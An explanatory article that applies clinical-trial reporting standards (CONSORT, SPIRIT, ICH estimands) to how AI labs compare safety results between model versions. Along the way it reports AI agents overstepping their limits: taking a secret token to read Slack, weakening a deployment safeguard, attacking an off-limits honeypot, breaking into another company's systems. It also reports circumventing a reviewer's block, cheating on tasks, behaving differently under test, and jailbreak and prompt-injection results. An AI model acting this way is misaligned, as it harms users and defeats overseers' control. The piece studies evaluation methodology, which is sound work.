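# Clinical trial reporting standards applied to safety comparisons between AI model versions

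## What do trial reports require, and how does a lab show that a new model is safer?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, release new versions every few months. They usually publish safety test results with each release, often beside the earlier model's results. Presenting the two together makes a version comparison, which is a claim that a new model is safer, less safe or no less safe than an earlier one, based on tests of both. Medicine has compared new treatments with old ones for far longer, and its journals have rules for reporting such comparisons. The best known are the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), a checklist for reports of randomised trials.

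OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a typical claim about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (Misaligned behaviour here is mostly overreach, such as using privileged access without clear approval.) A doctor who read that a new drug causes half as many strokes would expect the same report to give the number of strokes in each group, name who counted them, and show that the counting rule was set before the results were known, all of which are on CONSORT's list.

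### The randomised trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups, or arms, by chance. One arm gets the new treatment, and the other gets the comparator, which may be an older drug, usual care or a placebo (a dummy treatment). Other ways of assigning people can produce arms that differ before treatment starts. For example, doctors left to choose might give the new drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look good regardless of its effect. With enough participants, random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatment had an effect.

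An endpoint, which CONSORT calls an outcome, is what the researchers count. A trial normally bases its conclusion on one primary endpoint and has several secondary ones. Each must be defined precisely enough for two people to count it the same way, so "any stroke within twelve months of the first dose" is acceptable but "better health" is not. Many endpoints still require judgement, and a doctor who knows which patients had the new drug may judge their results too favourably. Trials guard against this by blinding people, who may be patients, carers, assessors or statisticians, so that they don't know which arm each patient is in.

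Researchers also write down their plan, called the protocol, before they start. They register the trial by entering the protocol's main points in a public registry, with a date, so that anyone can later compare the reported endpoint with the planned one. SPIRIT, a companion checklist from 2013, lists what a protocol should contain. It has had 34 items since Chan, Boutron and colleagues revised it in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (2025).

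### What CONSORT asks for

Trial reports often leave out details that readers need. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, cite extensive evidence of this and note that incomplete reporting may go together with biased estimates of treatment effects. They open by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, add that trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate the effect of the treatment. Readers therefore need to see the methods to tell which results to discount.

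Two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996, which was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2025 revision, the CONSORT group presented possible changes to 317 people in a three-round survey, and then to 30 experts at a meeting. Well over half of the people surveyed were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists. Many journals endorse the CONSORT checklist, and these journals publish more complete reports, though nobody has proved that the endorsement is the cause.

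The 2025 checklist has 30 items. Some are clerical, such as identifying the study as a randomised trial. Others go to the heart of whether a reader can believe the result:

- Authors give the registration number and date, and state where a reader can find the protocol and the plan for the statistics.
- They describe the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
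- They define each outcome down to the measurement, the way they aggregate it and the time point, and they explain how they settled on the number of participants.
- They state who was blinded and how.
- They disclose important changes made after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis that they had not planned.
- For each outcome they give the result in each arm, the number of people behind it, the size of the effect and its precision.
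- They report all harms in each group.

The 2025 CONSORT checklist is worded more strictly than the 2010 version, as Hopewell, Chan and Collins's *Comparison of CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT 2010 checklists* (2025) shows. In 2010, authors had to report "all important harms". The 2025 checklist drops the word "important", which leaves authors less freedom to decide which harms matter. For yes-or-no outcomes, the 2010 checklist recommended giving the effect in both absolute and relative terms, and the 2025 checklist requires both. It also adds data sharing and the handling of missing data.

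The checklist comes with a flow diagram that tracks participants through the trial. *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people the researchers assessed for eligibility in the top box, and the number they excluded, with reasons, in a side box. The diagram then splits into the two arms, and each arm has boxes for how many people received the treatment, how many were lost to follow-up, and how many were included in the analysis of the primary outcome. A gap between the number who entered an arm and the number in its final analysis is a warning sign, because the patients who do badly on a drug may be the ones who stop coming.

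CONSORT governs what trial reports disclose. It contains no recommendations for designing, running or analysing a trial, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to score quality. A report of an unblinded trial can satisfy the blinding item by stating that nobody was blinded. An AI lab could likewise answer every item candidly and still have run a weak test, but readers would at least be able to see that the test was weak.

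### How a lab compares two versions

Take an invented lab that wants to know whether its new version gives fewer answers that break its safety policy.

The lab first assembles prompts, the messages or tasks it will give the models. Suppose it has 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (a system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests) describes two sources of prompts. Some are conversations that represent difficult cases from actual use, and others are adversarial prompts that other AI models wrote to jailbreak GPT models, meaning to talk them out of refusing harmful requests. The lab's 1,000 prompts stand in for some larger range of uses. That range is part of the estimand, the exact statement of the quantity a study sets out to estimate.

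Next, the lab gives each prompt to both versions and records the answers. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. Each recorded answer is therefore one sample of what the model might have written. The results also depend on the test settings. OpenAI ran its main content-safety tests without the finished product's filters to see the model's own behaviour.

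A grader then decides whether each answer is a failure. The grader can be a person, but a lab with thousands of answers to read may well use another model, called an LLM judge. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations of this general kind, with no human graders. Like a trial's assessor, the grader needs an endpoint. In OpenAI's content-safety tests, the endpoint is whether the company's policies disallow the response or any action the model took.

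In the invented case, the grader finds 40 failures by the old version and 20 by the new one. The failure rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does the unwanted thing, is 4% for the old version and 2% for the new. The lab can truthfully announce that it has halved the failure rate or that it has cut the rate by two percentage points, but the two statements leave rather different impressions.

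How solid are the two rates? Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have brought somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval is a range that expresses this uncertainty: the method of calculating it is such that, over many repetitions of the test, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of prompts. For the old version it gives 2.8% to 5.2%, and for the new version 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the width of such a range takes four times as many prompts.

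The two ranges overlap slightly, but the lab can measure the improvement more precisely with a paired design, in which it gives both versions the same prompts and compares their results on each one. Suppose that both versions failed on 15 prompts, only the old one failed on 25, only the new one failed on 5, and both handled the remaining 955 well. Only the 30 prompts on which the results differed help show which version is safer, and the new version did better on 25 of them. If the lab treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, its interval for the improvement would run from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With pairing, it runs from 0.9 to 3.1. Pairing also identifies the 5 prompts on which the new version got worse, which readers would miss if the lab reported only that failures had halved.

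The last step is to publish the comparison in a system card, which Google calls a model card. These documents also cover many other topics, which in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include training data, safeguards, and the model's capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Labs can revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September 2026, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test. It lists the revisions by date at the top of the card, much as trial authors are supposed to disclose changes.

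Labs differ in how much of the comparison they report. OpenAI gives a rate for each version in many of its tests, and adds 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives only the change from an earlier model, in percentage points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* also gives only a change for text-to-text safety, −3.1%. If that means percentage points, the failure rate could have fallen from 40% to 36.9% or from 4% to 0.9%, and readers cannot tell which from that figure alone.

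Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives much of its summary in words. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single messages slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election-integrity results were slightly lower but "within the margin of error". An honest comparison of versions will often have mixed results like these, which no single word such as "safer" can describe.

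### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Most of what a trial report contains has a counterpart in model testing.

| In a clinical trial | In a version comparison | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Prompt or task | Both versions can take the same one |
| New treatment | New version, with its settings and safeguards | The lab can alter it during testing |
| Comparator | Old version | One model name can cover several releases |
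| Random allocation | Same prompts for both versions | Pairing takes its place |
| Endpoint | The failure that the grader counts | Close |
| Blinded assessor | Grader who cannot see which version wrote the answer | Close |
| Protocol and registration | Test plan with a date before the results | Close, if the lab publishes the plan |
| Flow diagram | Counts of prompts collected, dropped, answered and graded | Close |
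| Trial report | System card | The lab is its own publisher |

A lab comparing two models does not need random allocation, because both models can answer the same prompt. Clinical trials need it because a patient cannot take a drug and go without it at the same time. The nearest equivalents in medicine are the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, and the within-person trial, in which different parts of the body, such as the two eyes, receive different treatments. CONSORT has extensions for both. Model testing is cleaner than either, since the first drug in a crossover trial may still be acting when the second begins, while a model that starts each test afresh carries nothing over.

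Pairing is more limited in longer tests, where the conversation depends on what the model writes. OpenAI tests for mental-health risks with simulated users who react to the model's replies, and some of its jailbreak tests use attackers that change tactics from turn to turn. Two versions can begin such a test at the same point and face quite different messages by the tenth turn. Pairing also doesn't correct for an unfair prompt set. If a lab collects prompts on which its old version failed, the old version will look bad on them however carefully the lab matches the answers.

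AI models are easier to test repeatedly than medical treatments. A lab can give a model the same prompt fifty times overnight, and it can rerun the old version next year if it has kept it. This lets it estimate things that a clinical trial rarely could, such as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks for testing AI systems, did this for Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in content the model reads while working. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on. However, running ten prompts a hundred times each tells a lab a lot about those prompts but little about how the model responds to others. A lab can also easily run twenty tests and publish only the favorable results, so fixing a plan in advance matters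 at least as much as it does in medicine.

A more serious difference from drug trials is that a model can be trained on the test itself. If the new version's training data included the test prompts or close variants of them, it may pass without being safer in other situations. The old version didn't have that training, so the comparison could overstate the improvement.

OpenAI took precautions against this with Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that was not used to produce the training data, and it built some tests only after training had ended. One of these begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command from the model. At maximum reasoning effort, the old version tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and the new version in none. Astra cannot have memorised this test, because it was built after training, but it may well have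 practised on similar situations, since OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. OpenAI also cautions that zero failures in such a test do not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem with no good parallel in pharmacology.

An AI model, unlike a drug, can also change while keeping the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while the July versions stayed in use in some of its products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month. Readers can't check a later claim that a model is "safer than GPT-5.6 Sol" unless the claim includes the date of the Sol version used for comparison.

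Drug companies pay for trials of their own products, but regulators, ethics committees and journal editors use the protocol to oversee a trial. Chan and colleagues say the protocol should disclose whether the committee that monitors the incoming data is independent of the sponsor. An AI lab can write the prompts, train the model, choose the grader and decide when the results appear. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about its risk assessments, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", and a week later it had still not appeared.

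Labs do publish unfavourable results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* lists among its main points that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The overview for Astra acknowledges that the model's written reasoning is less reliable for catching misbehaviour than Sol's was. Such admissions count in a lab's favour, but they don't rule out that it omitted something else. To check, a reader would need the plan as well as the results.

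Outside testers help, within limits that the lab sets. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the surrounding filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout. Leading to a fix like this is about the best thing a test can do for safety. In a drug trial, the equivalent would be changing the pill's formula partway through, and a report that gave only the final refusal rate would omit that OpenAI had updated the model in response to the testers' findings.

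## What exactly is being compared?

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that one name can cover variants that refuse at very different rates. The same can be true of the old version's name, so readers can't tell from the two names alone which variants the lab compared.

Drug regulators dealt with a similar difficulty in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules. Suppose patients in a trial of two painkillers may take a rescue drug if their pain gets too bad. Patients on the weaker painkiller take more of the rescue drug and end up in about as little pain as the others. The painkillers are about equal if the question is how patients fare with a rescue drug available, but the stronger one is better if the question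 is how they would have fared without it. Both questions are sensible, and the data can't determine which one the trial should answer. ICH therefore wants the sponsor to write down the estimand, the exact effect to be estimated, before designing the trial and picking a method of analysis.

An estimand has five parts, each with a counterpart in model testing:

| Part | In the painkiller trial | In a version comparison |
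|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults recovering from knee surgery | The range of prompts or tasks that the test set stands for |
| Treatment | Each drug at a stated dose | Each version's checkpoint (a saved state of the model), system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards |
| Endpoint | Pain score after 24 hours | What the grader counts as a failure |
| Intercurrent events | Taking the rescue drug | Refusals, timeouts, switches to another model |
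| Summary measure | Difference in average score | Difference or ratio of failure rates, for a stated number of attempts |

An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or prevents it from being taken. Timeouts are a simple example. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a hacking-skill test in which Astra scored 39.0% and the older version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score, Astra's result is a little over three times Sol's, rather than seven times.

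The summary measure can matter just as much. In its tests of hidden malicious instructions, OpenAI averages over single attacks, and the share the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, a model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. A model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand all of 100 independent attacks only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

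### With and without the confirmation policy

The treatment is the easiest part for labs to leave vague, because a model in use comes with instructions and safeguards that also affect its behaviour. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be done safely. The endpoint was a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, which is the model's instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

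| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points | 82% |
| With the policy (default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points | 63% |

The policy alone cut Sol's rate by more than half. Astra's rate was already much lower without the policy, so there was much less for the policy to prevent. The contrast is greater for unauthorised transactions, where Astra's rate is 82% lower than Sol's without the policy (6.8% versus 38.0%) but only 42% lower with it (4.3% versus 7.4%).

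The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. Comparing the bare models shows what OpenAI's training achieved, while comparing the models with the policy is more useful to someone deciding whether to switch from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's own products. ICH describes a close medical parallel, in which a sponsor defines the treatment as a new drug added to whatever background therapy patients already get. Here, the policy is the background therapy. Comparing the bare old version with the new version plus the policy would give 84%, which is the wrong figure for either purpose. OpenAI doesn't make that comparison, and it labels the default setup clearly.

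The launch post also reports two results from a computer-use safety test. With a generic harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and no extra protections, the rate fell from 22.0% to 2.4%, a relative reduction of 89%. With Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands, it fell from 4.3% to 1.8%, a reduction of 58%. OpenAI notes that users of Codex, its coding product, never encounter the setup without confirmations. A headline writer could therefore report a reduction of anywhere from 58% to 89% for much the same improvement, and the figures closest to what users get are at the low end.

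### Naming the version

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT for trials in which the treatment itself involves AI. Under one of its 14 items, trial reports should state which version of the AI system the trial used, whether earlier supporting studies used the same version, and whether it changed during the trial. Where relevant, they should also describe what changed between versions and why.

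Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found that only 17 of 74 trial reports (23.0%) met the whole item. A report that named the version but left out another applicable detail didn't count. Still, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 trials, found a similar rate of 20%.

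Even a complete answer to the version item would not fully identify a language model. Ko and colleagues point out that current standards omit system prompts, inference settings (such as how randomly the model picks words) and how researchers accessed the model. Access matters because one name can refer to different products on the same day. OpenAI says that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its launch post means the version in its developer interface, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.

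Labs also keep updating old versions, which complicates comparisons. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for earlier models may come from later builds than the ones it tested at launch. It also warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. ICH similarly warns that, in clinical trials, a naive comparison between data sources can mislead if the sources don't share an estimand.

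Testing the latest build of the old version is reasonable, since that is what the new version will replace. But it doesn't show whether the lab's models have become safer since the old version launched, because updates may have made the old version better or worse. A lab that wants to claim improvement since that launch has to keep the launch build and retest it with the current graders.

Small changes to a test can also change the results. Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3% when OpenAI ran a slightly updated test later that month. If the 7.3% had come from a new model, that model would have appeared to do this nearly 50% more often than Sol.

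### One honeypot, four figures

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack systems outside their assignment. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models hack into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof, and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure as a honeypot. This flag was easier to reach but off limits. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym.

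Astra never went for the honeypot. Sol often did, but OpenAI published four different figures for how often in September 2026, starting with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post from two days before the launch:

| Where the figure appears | Sol's rate | What OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch post, 1 September | 56% | Attempted to access the targets |
| Launch post | 48.2% | Went beyond the authorised target |
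| System card | 55.4% | Mounted a substantial attack, at maximum effort |
| Appendix to the card, 22 September | 59.6% attempted, 53.0% succeeded | A slightly updated test, at maximum effort |

Reasoning effort looks like the obvious explanation for the gap between 48.2% and 55.4%. But OpenAI notes that scores in the launch post are "the maximum at any effort". Taken literally, such a score can't be lower than the rate at maximum effort, provided both documents count the same thing in the same runs. (If OpenAI meant the *best* score at any effort, which here would be the lowest, effort could still explain the gap.)

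It seems more likely that the launch post counts successful attacks and the card counts attempts. The post gives Sol a rate of 0.29% on an "internal circumvention benchmark". In the card's test of blocked commands, Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of runs. These rates match, so the post's figure appears to leave out most of Sol's attempts to get round a block. The updated honeypot test also fits, because its attempts and successes are 6.6 points apart, close to the 7.2 points between the two figures in question. OpenAI doesn't spell this out, so it remains an inference.

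All four figures support the conclusion that Astra did better. The choice of endpoint matters more when comparing models that do attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, attempted to exploit the honeypot in 19.7% of cases and succeeded in 9.9%. Luna attacked a third as often as Sol but succeeded less than a fifth as often. Counting only successes makes a less skilled model look better behaved than it is, so a lab that wants to know what its models are inclined to do should count attempts.

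### When another model answers

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much intercurrent events can change what a test measures. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes filters that screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked prompts. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal and could choose whether to send the prompt on to Opus 4.8. Independent testers therefore had to decide which model's answers they were scoring. They were measuring ability, but anyone testing the product's safety would have to make the same decision.

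A clinical trial has this problem whenever patients stop taking their assigned drug or switch to the other one. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they actually took. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the plan. ICH warns that this analysis can be severely biased, because the patients who stay on one drug may differ from those who stay on the other.

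ICH offers five strategies for intercurrent events, and testers of AI models have used versions of most of them:

- Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers count the final outcome regardless of the event. This corresponds to intention-to-treat. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, did this with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 stepped in on roughly 8% of tasks, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first.
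- Under a composite strategy, the event itself counts as an outcome. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores with Opus 4.8's answers included and one that treated every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, and dropped from 2nd place to 94th.
- A hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened without the event. Running a model with its filters off is the obvious way to find out.
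- A principal stratum strategy covers only the cases in which the event would not occur. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, came close to this by also comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself. It passed 22.8% of them, against 22.0% when they included the tasks Opus 4.8 had helped with.
- Under a while on treatment strategy, researchers count only what happened before the event, which for an AI agent could mean its conduct up to a timeout.

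Labs may mix strategies within a single document. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI let another Claude model answer the health-test questions that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because they refused most questions. For two other tests, it used scores from Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Each choice is defensible, and OpenAI discloses them all in footnotes, but the scores in the "Fable" columns don't all come from the same product.

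Cheating can also be an intercurrent event. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and cautioned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Forkast reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

In a safety test, a refusal usually counts in the model's favour, so a filter can make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose the invented lab's next release comes with a filter that passes 100 of the 1,000 test prompts to another model. The new version answers the other 900 and fails on 18 of them, or 2.0%. The old version failed on 40 of 1,000, or 4.0%, so the lab announces that it has halved the failure rate. But 25 of the old version's failures were on the 100 prompts that the filter now removes. On the remaining 900,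 the old version failed 15 times, or 1.7%, so the new model did slightly worse. The new product, which includes the filter and the other model, may still be safer than the old version. If the other model fails on 5 of its 100 prompts, the product fails on 23 of the 1,000, or 2.3%.

With a paired design, the lab can avoid the misleading comparison by evaluating both versions only on the prompts that neither version's filter blocks.

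### A flow diagram for test cases

A reader could catch the invented lab's mistake if the system card tracked its test cases the way CONSORT's flow diagram tracks patients. Liu and colleagues adapted that diagram for trials of AI by separating the exclusion of people from the exclusion of input data, such as a scan too blurred for the system to use. A version comparison needs one count for each step between assembling the prompts and grading the answers. Written as a table, the invented lab's would look like this:

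| Stage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts assembled | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Excluded before testing, as duplicates or faulty | 150 | 150 |
| Run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashed or timed out | 0 | 0 |
| Passed to another model | 0 | 100 |
| Graded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures by the version itself | 40 | 18 |
| Failures by the other model | 0 | 5 |

ICH guidance already covers part of this, saying that trial reports should give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each group. Reports on models should also give a reason for each exclusion, including any failure that the lab removed after a second look. OpenAI mentions two such cases in its tests of agents built on Astra, where manual review found that a flagged attempt was a false positive.

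The Astra card reports some of the information that a flow diagram would show. To simulate coding work inside the company, OpenAI used past tasks in which the model had used at least one tool and whose conversation and files it could recover. It compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 of these tasks. A later comparison of GPT-6 Sol with the same earlier version covers 50,319 tasks, and a diagram would show what happened to the other 3,899. For a test with malicious emails, OpenAI reports 100 "valid" runs but not how many were invalid or why.

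Sometimes the cases left out of a comparison bear directly on its result. In one test, OpenAI planted a message board with improper instructions where a browsing agent might come across it, and calculated failure rates only from the runs in which the model found the board. Most models found it at least 96% of the time. GPT-6 Luna found it in 76% of runs and never followed the instructions, so its failure rate of zero excludes the 24% of runs in which it had no chance to follow them.

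## How much safer is the new model, in relative and absolute terms?

Once a lab has settled what it is comparing and which cases count, it has two failure rates. It can describe the gap between them in several ways, and some of them sound far more impressive than others. Trial reports use four main measures. If p_old is the old version's failure rate and p_new the new version's, then:

- The risk ratio is p_new / p_old.
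- The relative risk reduction is (p_old − p_new) / p_old, or 1 minus the risk ratio.
- The absolute risk reduction is p_old − p_new, in percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is 1 / (p_old − p_new), with the rates written as fractions. In medicine, it is how many patients must take the new drug instead of the old one for one fewer to have the bad outcome. For a language model, it is how many tasks must go to the new version instead of the old one to avoid one failure.

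The invented lab's failure rate fell from 4% to 2%. The risk ratio is 0.5, the relative reduction is 50%, and the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 50, meaning users would have to switch 50 tasks to the new model to avoid one failure on average. If the rate had fallen from 0.04% to 0.02%, the risk ratio and relative reduction would be the same, but users would have to switch 5,000 tasks to avoid one failure.

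CONSORT requires both absolute and relative measures for yes-or-no outcomes, and with both, readers can work out each version's failure rate. For example, if the new version's failure rate is 2 percentage points lower and that is a 50% relative reduction, the old version failed 4% of the time (2 / 0.5) and the new one fails 2% of the time. Either measure alone is consistent with many different pairs of rates.

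### How the format changes readers' judgement

*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, covers 35 studies in which health professionals or members of the public read the same information in different formats. Readers found a benefit more persuasive when it was presented as a relative reduction than as an absolute one, by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute figure. Readers also perceived the benefit as larger in the relative format, by 0.41 standard deviations, though with a much wider interval (0.03 to 0.79).

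Readers understood the two formats about equally well, so confusion doesn't obviously explain the difference. They found the number needed to treat harder to understand, so it is a poor choice for a lab's only absolute measure. They understood plain frequencies, such as "3 in 1,000", better than percentages. None of the studies measured what people did afterward.

In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, Malenka, Baron and colleagues (1993) asked 470 patients to choose between two drugs for an imaginary disease. The drugs worked equally well, but one drug's benefit was described in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. More patients chose the drug described in relative terms (56.8%) than the other (14.7%), and most of the rest were indifferent or couldn't decide.

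The way a risk reduction is presented can mislead even people who make such decisions for a living. In *Evidence based purchasing*, Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) sent members of English health authorities four summaries of the same trial results, presented as if they came from four different programmes. The summaries gave the relative reduction, the absolute reduction, the share of patients who avoided the bad outcome, and the number needed to treat. Of the 140 people who replied, 3 noticed that the results were identical. A manager who chooses between AI models based on their launch posts could be misled in much the same way.

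### Half as many flags in 54,218 tasks

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra drew "roughly half as many flags" as GPT-5.6 Sol is relative, but the system card also gives the underlying numbers. They come from a deployment simulation, in which a lab re-runs recorded real tasks with a new model and simulated tools to estimate how the model would behave in use.

OpenAI took coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, which could include using tools. Another language model supplied the tools' responses, and could run code in a reconstruction of the workspace to make them realistic. As a check, OpenAI showed Sol the original and the re-run side by side and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's re-run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell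 them apart.

OpenAI's monitor then rated the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. No turn was rated level 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The milder levels include overstated confidence and premature claims of success.

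| | Severe flags (level 3 or above) | Mild flags (levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 (0.135%) | 19.46% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 (0.063%) | 13.62% of tasks |
| Risk ratio | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Relative reduction | 53% | 30% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.072 points | 5.84 points |
| Tasks per flag avoided | 1,390 | 17 |

Astra had 39 fewer severe flags, a 53% reduction, and about 3,200 fewer tasks with mild flags, a 30% reduction. A reader who saw only the percentages wouldn't know that the 30% represents about 80 times as many cases. The larger count doesn't make the mild flags more important, since one deleted database can matter more than a great many overconfident summaries.

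Coding agents handle so many tasks that even a reduction of 0.072 percentage points can add up. Over ten million tasks, the same rates would give about 13,500 severe flags for Sol and 6,300 for Astra. Switching to Astra would avoid about 7,200 flags, but a company planning the switch would also want to know that about 6,300 would remain. These numbers are rough because they are based on small counts and assume that the monitor's flags are correct and that neither model behaved differently because it suspected a test.

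They also assume that the ten million tasks would resemble the original 54,218. OpenAI warns against this, and treats the simulation mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. Its examples of flagged cases suggest why. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked for emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only the main branch to go live. OpenAI's engineers routinely work with credentials and production systems that an agent can misuse, while a student who wants help with a spreadsheet gives the agent access to few of these. But an outside user may be less likely to notice when an agent oversteps, and some outside users want it to do harm.

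The simulation also re-ran only the final turn of each task, so 0.063% is a rate per final turn. It probably understates the rate per job, because an agent has more chances to overstep in a job with dozens of turns.

The number of flags avoided depends heavily on the starting rate. If severe flags were ten times rarer in outside use and Astra still cut them by 53%, users would avoid one for every 13,900 tasks. If severe flags were ten times more common, users would avoid one for every 139 tasks.

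### Counting successes or failures

In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions), Sol withstood 96.23% of attacks and Astra withstood 99.79%, an increase of 3.56 percentage points, or 3.7% in relative terms. The same results mean that the share of successful attacks fell by 94%, from 3.77% (about 1 in 27) to 0.21% (about 1 in 476).

The absolute change is 3.56 points whether a lab counts failures or successes. The relative change is about 25 times as large for failures as for successes, so a lab must state which it counted. Failures are the better choice for safety because they are the cases that hurt someone. They also remain informative when a model is close to perfect. A later version that withstood 99.99% of these attacks would score only 0.20 points higher than Astra, but it would eliminate 95% of the remaining failures.

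In the Astra card, OpenAI counts successes in some tests and failures in others. Gray Swan counts attacks that got through, and estimates 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. This drop of 18.5 points, or 69%, is a larger absolute improvement than the 3.56 points in the other test, but a smaller relative one. The two tests also used different attacks, and Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts.

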